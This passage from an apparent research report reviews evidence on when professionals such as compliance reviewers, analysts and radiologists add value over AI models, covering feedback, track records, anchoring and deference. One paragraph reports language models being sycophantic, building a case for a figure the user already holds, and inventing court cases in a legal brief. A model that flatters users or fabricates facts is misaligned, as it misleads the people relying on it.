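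Skilled judgments also feel no different from unskilled ones. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he knew each candidate. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality. An analyst who reads five articles based on the same press release will find that they agree, and she may feel surer than one article would justify.

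### Selective feedback

Selective feedback means learning the outcome only for cases decided one way. A bank investigates the alerts its reviewers escalate but not the ones they close, so nobody learns that an alert was wrongly closed unless the police or a regulator later uncovers the crime.

Suppose two reviewers each close 900 alerts and escalate 100, and for each, 20 of the escalated alerts turn out to be real. One missed two crimes among the alerts she closed, and the other missed 40. Their records look identical, and neither can tell from her own experience whether she missed two crimes or 40.

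Compliance reviewers get more feedback on some overrides than on others. A reviewer who escalates an alert that the model recommended closing may learn from the investigation whether she was right, but if she closes an alert that the model recommended escalating, she usually doesn't find out. The second kind of override can do more damage, because a missed case is usually far more harmful than an unnecessary investigation.

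The feedback the compliance analyst does get can also mislead her. In nearly all the mistakes she sees, she sent an innocent customer for investigation. After a few years of this, she could reasonably conclude that she is too cautious and start closing more alerts. Her visible record would improve even if she were missing more crimes.

Investment analysts are better placed than compliance staff to judge their own added value, since a company's earnings and share price become public whether or not anyone followed the analyst's advice. An analyst who told her fund to avoid a share can look up two years later how it performed. But she has to choose to check, and she is more likely to remember the shares the fund bought.

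Hospitals can sometimes use follow-up scans to fill in missing outcomes. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. That doesn't prove the overrides were wrong, since treatment might have cleared some of the clots, but it is more than most professionals find out about their overrides.

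The same radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started looking less carefully. A falling override rate fits both explanations, and the radiologists might not know which is true.

### How many cases a track record needs

Even with full feedback, an individual's record rarely settles whether her overrides help. Suppose an analyst's override counts as a success if her forecast is closer than the model's to the company's actual earnings. Someone with no edge would succeed half the time. If her true success rate is p, the number of independent overrides she needs is about:

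n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The figure 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of mistaking luck for a difference from 50%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real edge.

| True success rate | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 53% | About 2,200 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 47 |

An analyst who overrides the model every quarter for 15 companies makes 60 overrides a year, so she would need more than 36 years to prove a 53% success rate. She would need even longer because her overrides aren't independent. If she is more optimistic than the model about 15 retailers and consumers unexpectedly spend more, she could be right 15 times for a single reason.

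A short record can overstate or understate an analyst's skill. About one in ten analysts with no edge would get at least 30 of their first 50 overrides right, and could easily believe they had a talent for it. An analyst with a true success rate of 53% has more than a one in four chance of being wrong more often than right over 50 overrides.

A reviewer who escalates alerts that the model recommended closing breaks even if only about 2% of those escalations turn out to be real cases, again assuming that a missed case costs as much as 50 wasted investigations. But showing that her true rate is 3% rather than 2% would still take about 1,750 escalations with known outcomes.

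An analyst can detect a large edge in one kind of case much sooner, as the last row of the table shows, but she has to define that kind of case in advance. If she has no edge and sorts her past overrides into 20 categories to see where she did well, about one should pass a 5% test by luck.

### Experiments on self-assessment

Fügener and colleagues tested metaknowledge directly. In two main experiments with 902 participants, people and an AI system classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels for each. In one arrangement, people could classify a photograph themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. In another, the AI could hand photographs to people.

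In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people and an AI classifying photographs together did better than the AI alone only when the AI chose which photographs to hand over. Even people who were poor at the task then improved the results. People who chose for themselves delegated badly, and they improved only slightly after the researchers taught them to keep the photographs they were certain of and pass on the rest. They followed the rule diligently and showed no general aversion to the AI, but they misjudged which photographs they could classify. The main experiments gave no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn. Professionals wouldn't necessarily do better. The researchers cite earlier work in which training barely improved metaknowledge (knowing what one knows), and some in which trained experts had less of it than novices.

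Another experiment separated self-knowledge from skill. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people to estimate the chance that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Some participants also saw an AI's estimate for some of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

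Participants with low ability gained more from the AI, as one would expect, because they had more mistakes to correct. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their ability more accurately gained more, and people who knew they were bad at the task gained the most. Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it did.

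Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was one standard deviation (roughly, the typical difference between radiologists) closer to their actual accuracy gained about half a percentage point more.

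This modestly supports the idea that self-knowledge helps professionals. The link may not be causal, and it fell just short of the 5% significance threshold when Martin, who also worked on the original experiment, gave each radiologist equal weight. Average confidence is also a crude measure of self-knowledge, because a radiologist who is overconfident on half her cases and underconfident on the other half can get a perfect score. When Martin compared confidence with accuracy within ten bands of confidence, the association was weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

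People who overrate themselves will keep their own judgment when the model's is better. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) connect reliance on AI to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their competence, and conclude that this illusion can hinder appropriate reliance. But a trivia tournament with language models showed that competent people can be overconfident too.

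*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who teamed up with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on its own unless the team muted it for the rest of the match. In the other, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and made a final choice.

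Teams were fairly good at deciding when to mute an AI. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving it on throughout, and muting gave them 79% of the largest possible gain. They timed only 9% of these decisions perfectly, but perfect timing required knowing exactly how every later question would go. In 73% of cases they muted too late, often after the AI had already lost them points.

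Teams of human players did worse when an AI teammate agreed with them. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the humans, teams failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The most skilled teams were especially likely to make this mistake.

Practice seemed to help, as teams' error rate on the jointly answered questions fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. Some of the improvement could also have come from the rounds' different themes. Trivia is well suited to learning because players hear the right answer within moments, and closing alerts offers no comparable chance to practise.

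In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy could improve by knowing when to trust people over an AI. They put 1,886 questions, on subjects from science to spotting deception, to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without specialist training. On the questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human respondents 49.9%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always knowing when to switch to the human answer would have raised the AI's accuracy by at most about nine percentage points. A rule that switched according to the AI's and the humans' confidence added 0.4 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

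Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where the AI was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. The improvement was clear only where the AI's main answer was right; on the other questions it was small and could have been due to chance. People improved mostly by adopting correct suggestions, so their higher accuracy was poor evidence that they could catch the AI's errors. Specialists might do better on questions in their own field.

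People can also misjudge the effect of AI on their work even when they see the results immediately. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on code they knew well. Using early-2025 AI tools made them 19% slower, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. They could see how long each task took, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. A compliance reviewer who always opens the model's recommendation first has the same problem, because she never sees what she would have decided alone.

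### Whether pairs outperform the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If people generally knew when to trust themselves, the pairs should have done at least as well as the better partner.

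The average combines two opposite results. Margondai and colleagues report from the same analysis that pairs outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People's added value was therefore negative on average in the experiments where the AI was stronger.

One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at spotting bad advice. Another is that the stronger partner, human or AI, usually deserves more trust, and people give their own judgment too much weight whether or not they are the stronger one. The pooled results can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate today's language models.

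Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the original. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations but still did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates of the gap with the better partner overlap, so the evidence doesn't show that pairs have become worse at combining their strengths.

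Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether a person adds anything to what the AI does alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They found that human-AI pairs came closer to the better partner's performance, or exceeded it, when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

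Margondai and colleagues also describe a study of physicians in which the AI, GPT-4, was much stronger than the people using it. Physicians with access to the model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians who used it could see its answers but evidently didn't recognise how often those answers were better than their own.

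Even someone with perfect knowledge of her own accuracy may be unable to use an AI system safely if she doesn't know how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove this for a forecaster who wants to be sure that using the AI's output will improve her forecast. In their basic mathematical model, some fixed adjustment towards the AI is guaranteed to help only if:

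γ < δ × N

Here, γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's output and the truth, and N is the share of variation in her own forecasts that is random error. If her forecasts are already good, N is small, so with even a little shared error, the AI isn't guaranteed to improve them. If the errors are unrelated or tend to be opposite, she can safely give the AI some weight as long as she is sure its output has some relationship to the truth.

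Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model forecasts of real events and social science results and found that their errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably eliminate it. Their theorem is about whether the AI adds value to the person's judgment, but it also explains why professionals need more than self-knowledge to decide when to rely on a model.

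### When self-assessment can be trusted

A professional has good grounds for overriding a model in a true broken-leg case, where she knows a decisive fact that the model's data leave out, such as a factory fire. She doesn't need a track record to justify the override, but she does need an up-to-date account of what data the model uses.

For subtler judgments, a professional needs a record of the views she formed before seeing the model's output, for the same kind of case and the same version of the model. She also needs to know how overrides in both directions turned out. An analyst who forecasts quarterly earnings for companies whose suppliers she visits can build such a record, and a large edge over the model could show within a year or two. A reviewer of sanctions matches can also build one if identity documents show whether she was right about both the matches she dismisses and those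 she confirms.

Professionals cannot reliably judge their own added value from a feeling of certainty, a handful of memorable successes or skill at a related task. Their self-assessment is also unreliable when outcomes take years to arrive, as with most long-term views on shares, or stay hidden, as with most closed alerts. In these cases, self-doubt is no more reliable than confidence. A reviewer who closes alerts might be catching many of the model's mistakes or introducing new ones, and she would see much the same feedback either way.

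## How doubt about one's own judgment leads to deference

A reviewer who can't tell whether her overrides help still has to decide what to do with the next alert. Following the model can look like the obvious choice, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. She does not know in which cases her judgment is better than the model's.
2. On average, the model is right more often than she is.
3. When they disagree, she is therefore probably the one who is wrong.
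4. Departing from the model takes effort, and people may blame her if she turns out to be wrong.
5. She should therefore follow the model, even when she knows something it does not.

For some decisions this reasoning is sound. For others it leads her to give up exactly the judgments the firm pays her for.

### Who the argument applies to

Professionals who don't know where their judgment adds value don't always doubt it, because some of them overrate themselves. The argument that doubt leads to deference applies to those who are aware that they don't know.

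She may also have little evidence that the model has the better record. Banks seldom learn what became of the alerts they closed, so nobody may have measured the model's accuracy on them, and people then rely on their general impression of AI. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, some of which show that such impressions can be unreliable. Keding and Meissner gave AI advice to 150 senior executives making research and development investments. The advice improved their decisions, but the executives overestimated its reliability because it seemed objective. Duan and colleagues found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. An analyst who has found a chatbot good at summarising company filings might therefore trust its earnings forecasts without evidence that they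 are accurate.

### What a disagreement shows

Suppose a reviewer who checks names against a sanctions list is right in 80% of cases, the model is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 names, they disagree on 26. The model is right on 18 of these (0.9 × 0.2 × 100) and the reviewer on eight (0.1 × 0.8 × 100). Because the model is right in about 69% of their disagreements, it is rational for the reviewer to defer to it if she knows nothing else about a case.

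The case for deferring gets stronger if the analyst and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on five names out of 100, rather than the two expected with independent errors, the model is right in 75% of their disagreements, because she can catch fewer of its errors.

The result is very different for names originally written in Arabic, which make up one case in ten. She is right on 95% of these names and the model on 70%. Out of 100 such names, on average, she is right and the model wrong on 28.5, while the model is right and she is wrong on 3.5. The model is therefore right in about 11% of these disagreements, and she would be wrong to apply the 69% figure to an Arabic name.

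Experience can encourage that mistake. If she tallies every disagreement that a passport later settles, she will find, correctly, that the model was right about 69% of the time. But about one disagreement in eight concerns an Arabic name, and in those she is right about nine times out of ten. If she stops overriding the model because of her tally, she will defer to it in those cases too.

Doubt can also make a professional discount her confidence in a single case. Suppose she is 95% sure, and she is right 95% of the time when she feels this sure. If the model is right in 90% of such cases, she should override it when they disagree, because she will be right 68% of the time. If she distrusts her confidence and relies on her overall record of 80% instead, her chance of being right appears to be only 31%, so she defers to the model. Relying on the overall record may well be wise for someone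 whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

These figures also weight all errors equally. If a missed match does far more harm than a wasted investigation, she should escalate a name the model has cleared even when she is probably wrong.

### How a model's output weakens independent judgment

A professional can also defer without any such reasoning, because the model's output can change her judgment before she notices a disagreement.

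One way this happens is through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. An analyst who would have forecast earnings of $5 a share from her supplier notes might forecast $4.60 from the same notes if she sees the model's $4.40 first. She would think she had disagreed with the model by 20 cents, when without seeing its figure she would have disagreed by 60.

Several of the experiments that Romeo and Conti review fit this pattern. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Cabitza and colleagues, however, found that seeing the AI's output first improved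 doctors' overall accuracy, even though it made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their initial answer, or trusted the AI too much later if it had agreed with them.

Time pressure strengthens the effect. Romeo and Conti report that Cao and colleagues found people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to study the case beforehand. The effect was weaker in tasks that required more logical reasoning, such as spatial puzzles. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites similar work by Snyder and colleagues, in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. Relying on the model can be a sensible way for a reviewer with a long queue of alerts to save time, but it leaves her least able to use her own knowledge.

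People also have less reason to check a model when it is more accurate. Suppose a check always reveals the right answer, but avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to a person as a correct decision. If the model is right 88% of the time, checking is worthwhile because it corrects an error in 12% of cases. She checks everything and gets every case right. If the model improves to 92%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so she stops and final accuracy falls to 92%. That might suit the firm too, since it saves her time. But the firm is worse off when a mistake harms it far more than it harms her, as missing a money launderer might.

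Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew how well the applicants had scored. Some recruiters worked with an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some with one that was right about 75%, and others with a perfect AI or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

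Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI followed it 74% of the time, while those with the 75%-accurate AI followed it 53% of the time. These rates are better evidence that the groups differed than of how much. If they simply measured agreement with the AI's yes-or-no answers, recruiters with the weaker AI would have had to catch nearly all its errors to be as accurate as they were. Recruiters with the weaker AI also spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, who took about as long as recruiters without AI, around 20 seconds. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made people more careful than usual, rather than the better one making them careless.

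The effect on accuracy is uncertain. Recruiters without AI made the right choice 72.3% of the time. Dell'Acqua's estimates imply 74.4% for recruiters with the better AI and 75.4% for those with the weaker one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a score that also reflected recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

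Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the experiment, that recruiters with the better AI relied on it too little. They would have scored about 85% by following it every time, but their overrides lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the two groups' instructions differed only slightly, for example "very well" for one AI and "well" for the other. The two interpretations are compatible, since recruiters could have looked too briefly to catch the AI's errors and still have overruled it when it was right.

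Agreement with a model can mislead as well, if the person and the model rely on the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a customer is laundering money at 1%. She spots a payment to a shell company, which multiplies the odds by ten and raises the chance to about 9%. The model recommends escalation because of the same payment. If she treats its recommendation as separate and equally strong evidence, she will put the chance at about 50%, though it is still 9%. The same double counting can make her too sure that an alert is a false alarm, so that she sees little reason to read the rest of the file.

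Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found correlation neglect among professional radiologists, who treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. In a mathematical model that Amin and colleagues based on this finding, even a moderate overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's does enough damage that only a strong AI makes up for it. A model that repeats the person's own bias is also less useful as a check. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) calculates that an adviser with the opposite bias was about 8% more informative than one who shared the person's bias.

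Language models add a further difficulty because their mistakes can read as well as their correct answers. A risk score of 0.55 signals doubt, but a draft narrative can present an invented fact in the same confident tone as one from the customer's file. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people mistake polish for reliability, and cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. An analyst who mentions her $5 forecast and asks for an opinion may get a well-written case for $5. She will feel that the model has confirmed her view, though it has mostly repeated it. The paper argues from other people's research and doesn't measure how often either problem affects professional work.

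### Blame and reputation

Fear of blame can make a professional defer to a model even when she is justifiably confident in her own judgment. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses a person who suffers an extra personal penalty if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty might be an audit, a manager's criticism or the pain of a loss she could have avoided by following the recommendation.

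To apply their mathematics to alerts, let I be the cost of a wasted investigation and M the cost of a missed case. Let E be the extra cost to the reviewer of escalating an innocent alert that the model recommended closing. The bank wants her to escalate whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds:

I / (I + M)

But the threshold that suits her personally is:

(I + E) / (I + E + M)

If a missed case costs 50 times as much as a wasted investigation, the bank's threshold for investigating is about 2%. Suppose that wrongly overriding the model feels to her as bad as wasting five investigations, so E is four. Her threshold rises to about 9%, and she will close an alert that she believes has a 5% chance of being real, so the bank loses the benefit of her private information.

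The same embarrassment has almost no effect when the model recommends escalating. To close such an alert, she would need to be 98.2% sure it was innocent instead of 98.0%. A little embarrassment distorts her decisions most when the model recommends closing, which is also when deferring wrongly does the most harm.

McLaughlin and Spiess's work is theoretical, but they cite a study by Albright which found that algorithmic recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. Evidence that a sense of responsibility changes behaviour is weaker. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, stressing people's responsibility didn't significantly change how thoroughly they checked an AI's recommendations, though warning them about possible errors did. Blame can also make reviewers less likely to defer if rules hold them answerable for approving a bad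 recommendation.

Investors' careers create a similar pressure. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers worried about their reputations can have good reason to copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. The theory, summarised in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), assumes that able managers each see part of the same truth while poor managers see only noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, which makes agreement look like a sign of ability.

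For example, suppose half of all managers are skilled, two skilled managers always agree, and any other pair agrees half the time. Before anyone knows how an investment turned out, a manager who agrees with a colleague has a 60% chance of being skilled, and one who disagrees has a 33% chance. Managers who agree also share the blame if they both lose money.

Scharfstein and Stein wrote about managers copying other people, but the same could happen with a model if clients and employers believe that able analysts usually agree with it. An analyst who publishes $5 and misses would then look worse than one who publishes the model's $4.40 and misses by as much. If clients instead pay her for views they can't get from a model, matching it won't help her reputation. Her existing reputation matters too. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a mathematical model in which fund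 managers with good reputations invest in private information and those with poor reputations herd. A junior analyst may therefore defer more than a senior one, even if both have spoken to the same supplier.

### Why people also reject good advice

People often ignore models that are better than they are, so doubt does not always lead to deference. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which is the best-known evidence of algorithm aversion. Losing some trust after an error is reasonable. But if a reviewer who is right 80% of the time abandons a model that is right 90% of the time because of its errors, she will make about 20 mistakes in 100 cases instead of about ten.

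*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) contrasts this finding with evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which members of the public were more receptive to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Seventy national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than the public did, but they heavily discounted all advice, so they weren't averse to algorithms in particular.

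People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, an explanation that *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020) takes from earlier research. For example, an analyst may remember the supplier's remark behind her $5 forecast but not know why the model forecasts $4.40.

The radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average, although seeing contextual information about the patient did. Doubt about one's own judgment doesn't easily explain this underweighting, which is strong evidence against the idea that professionals generally defer. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

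A little distrust of an AI could be useful. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, people who underestimate an AI check more of its output and so make better decisions. But he assumes that checking always produces the right answer. If a reviewer's check is less accurate than the AI, the same distrust will make her decisions worse.

### What decides which mistake someone makes

First impressions have some influence on how much people rely on a system. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A reviewer who starts the week the model catches a major fraud may therefore rely on it more than one who starts the week it raises an obvious false alarm.

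Knowledge of AI also affects reliance, but reliance doesn't fall steadily as knowledge grows. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. Professional expertise offers some protection, but professionals' attitudes to AI don't reliably predict whether they will rely on it. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but still relied on it.

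People also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide whether to end teachers' contracts after seeing an algorithm's scores. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a teacher with a Dutch one. The researchers found no general automation bias, and two other studies in the review found no automation bias either. A compliance reviewer who behaved this way would defer to the model about customers she already distrusted and override it for those who seemed familiar.

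An analyst who always gives her own forecast the same weight could rely on a model too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose that weight is 30%, so when she expects $5 and the model's forecast is $4.40, she publishes $4.58. If a supplier visit justifies giving her forecast a weight of 60%, the best figure is $4.76, so she has relied on the model too much and her figure is 18 cents too low. If her forecast deserves no weight, the best figure is $4.40, so she has relied on the model too little and her figure is 18 cents too high.

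Some evidence suggests that people rely on algorithms out of fixed habit. Balakrishnan and colleagues, cited in *Discretion in the Loop*, found that people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) analysed more than 50,000 predictions and found that people who received algorithmic advice on every case responded to it only weakly and often failed to recognise the cases where it would have helped them most. A fixed habit could also reconcile the findings on radiologists, who might give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it too closely when it is wrong.

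A reviewer can't give a model's answer 30% of the weight in a yes-or-no decision, so it matters which cases she overrides. A striking detail, such as an odd address, will often prompt her to do so. An Arabic name that she reads easily may not seem unusual to her, so when the model disagrees with her, she remembers its record and defers. Suppose she uses her own judgment on a tenth of all names, none of them Arabic, while a colleague with the same skills does so only on the Arabic names, which are also a tenth of the total. She will be right in 88.6% of cases and her colleague in 92.5%.

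## Where analysts add to models in investment work

Companies publish their earnings and exchanges publish share prices, so researchers can compare the accuracy of analysts' forecasts with a model's, which they cannot do for closed alerts. In these comparisons, analysts are usually a little less accurate than a good model but still have information that the model lacks, especially about companies whose value is hard to judge from their accounts. It is less clear that analysts can use this information well themselves, because in the most favourable study a computer combined their forecasts with the model's.

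### Price targets from 2001 to 2018

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built a model to predict share prices 12 months ahead and compared its predictions with analysts' price targets. They gave it company accounts, disclosures, and industry and economic data, but excluded analysts' forecasts. The model was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024).

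The model's lead over analysts is small, and Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) explain in a draft of the same paper that they kept improving the model until they were confident it beat analysts as a group. The data also end before analysts had language models, so the results describe an earlier period.

Analysts tend to be too optimistic, and in the draft their median price forecast was 8% too high. But correcting their forecasts for predictable biases raised their share of wins against the model only from 45.5% to 46.5% in the published results. Most of the model's lead must therefore have come from something else, probably its ability to process more information.

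The analysts did relatively well on companies with many intangible assets, such as research and expertise, and on companies in financial distress. Accounts reveal little about whether a research team is close to a breakthrough. A distressed company's future may depend on one negotiation with its lenders, and the model has few similar cases to learn from. The analysts also did relatively well on small companies and those whose shares rarely trade. The model did better on companies that published a lot of information, which the researchers measured by counting the notices that American companies file after important events.

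These results show where analysts beat the model more often than usual, but that may still be less than half the time. So an analyst who covers software companies can't conclude from them that she should override a model's software forecasts.

The researchers then built a combined forecast by giving a new version of the model the analysts' views as extra data. As well as the analyst's own price target, it received:

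- other analysts' targets for the company from the previous 90 days, and how accurate they had been
- a version of the analyst's target corrected for bias
- the average target of the analysts with the better records over the previous five years
- the analyst's experience and the size of the brokerage

The new model learned from past cases how much weight to give each input. It beat the first model, which did not use analysts' views, in 54.8% of forecasts, according to Alpha Architect, an investment research site. The analysts' targets therefore contained information that the first model lacked, even though they were less accurate than its forecasts.

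No analyst in this study saw the model's forecast and decided how far to follow it. The combined forecast shows how useful analysts' judgments are when a well-trained algorithm weights them. A firm that only gives its analysts the model's output could get a worse result. Because the combined model also used the views of other analysts, its success doesn't show that any one of them added value.

The draft also shows that analysts can beat the model less often and still add as much value. Analysts at large brokerages were more likely to beat the model than those at small ones, but both contributed about equally to the combined forecast. Analysts working alone lost to the model more often when a company published a lot of information, but they contributed no less to the combined forecast for those companies. An analyst who falls behind on a company's filings may still know something that isn't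 in them.

In the published results, the combined forecast also avoided about 90% of analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the model's. Cao and colleagues called an error extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years.

These percentages make the improvement over analysts look larger than it was, because the combined forecast kept many extreme errors that only the model had made. The draft has lower percentages, 76% and 32%, but gives enough detail to count all the extreme errors. Out of 1,000 forecasts, analysts made 108 extreme errors and the model made 124, with 25 cases where both did. The combined forecast made about 99, which is 20% fewer than the model but only 8% fewer than the analysts. The published percentages imply a larger reduction than this, but still a smaller one than they seem to show.

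Some firms sell satellite images of shops' car parks, which show how busy the shops are. In the draft, analysts also became more likely to beat the model, which lacked these images, when the images were available for companies they covered. The improvement was statistically significant only at brokerages that were hiring people with AI skills. The analysts' extra knowledge came from data that someone could also add to the model.

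### Richer reports and less accurate forecasts

Giving analysts more information does not always improve their forecasts. In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that answers questions in ordinary English, draws charts and assembles presentations from FactSet's databases. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compares research reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. The sample contains 46,853 report-company pairs from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages.

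After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods than the comparison reports. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to the comparison group, by about 0.16 standard deviations of the errors that analysts made on the same company. Investors also traded less in response to them.

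The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, meaning those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. For analysts with lighter workloads, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from zero.

Xue and colleagues conclude that Mercury made information easier to find but left analysts with more to check and reconcile. After Mercury's launch, reports that cited FactSet contained more conflicting evidence about earnings, and reports with more conflicting evidence had less accurate forecasts.

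To test whether the information itself had got worse, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They gave it the evidence in each report, figures from the company's history and the recent average of analysts' forecasts. They trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The random forest was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall, and its forecasts did not get worse for reports that cited FactSet after the launch, even those by the busiest analysts.

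This suggests that the reports still contained useful information that the analysts did not make the best use of. But the comparison favours the random forest in two ways. It learned partly from later years, which the researchers acknowledge may have let it use later information to predict earlier outcomes. It also worked from finished reports, in which analysts had already decided what was worth including. Checking and selecting that evidence may have taken up their time.

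The researchers also couldn't see who used Mercury, so they inferred its use from citations of FactSet, which analysts had cited for ordinary data long before the tool existed. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later group probably includes many reports that would not have cited it before. Xue and colleagues found no similar change in reports that cited other data companies, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation. Their results were similar when they adjusted for differences between the two groups of reports, but they can't rule out that analysts who turned to FactSet differed in ways the data don't show.

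The study is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, because an analyst who adopted a misleading answer from Mercury would look the same in the data as one who ran out of time to read 20 good sources.

### Why AI can help some analysts and hurt others

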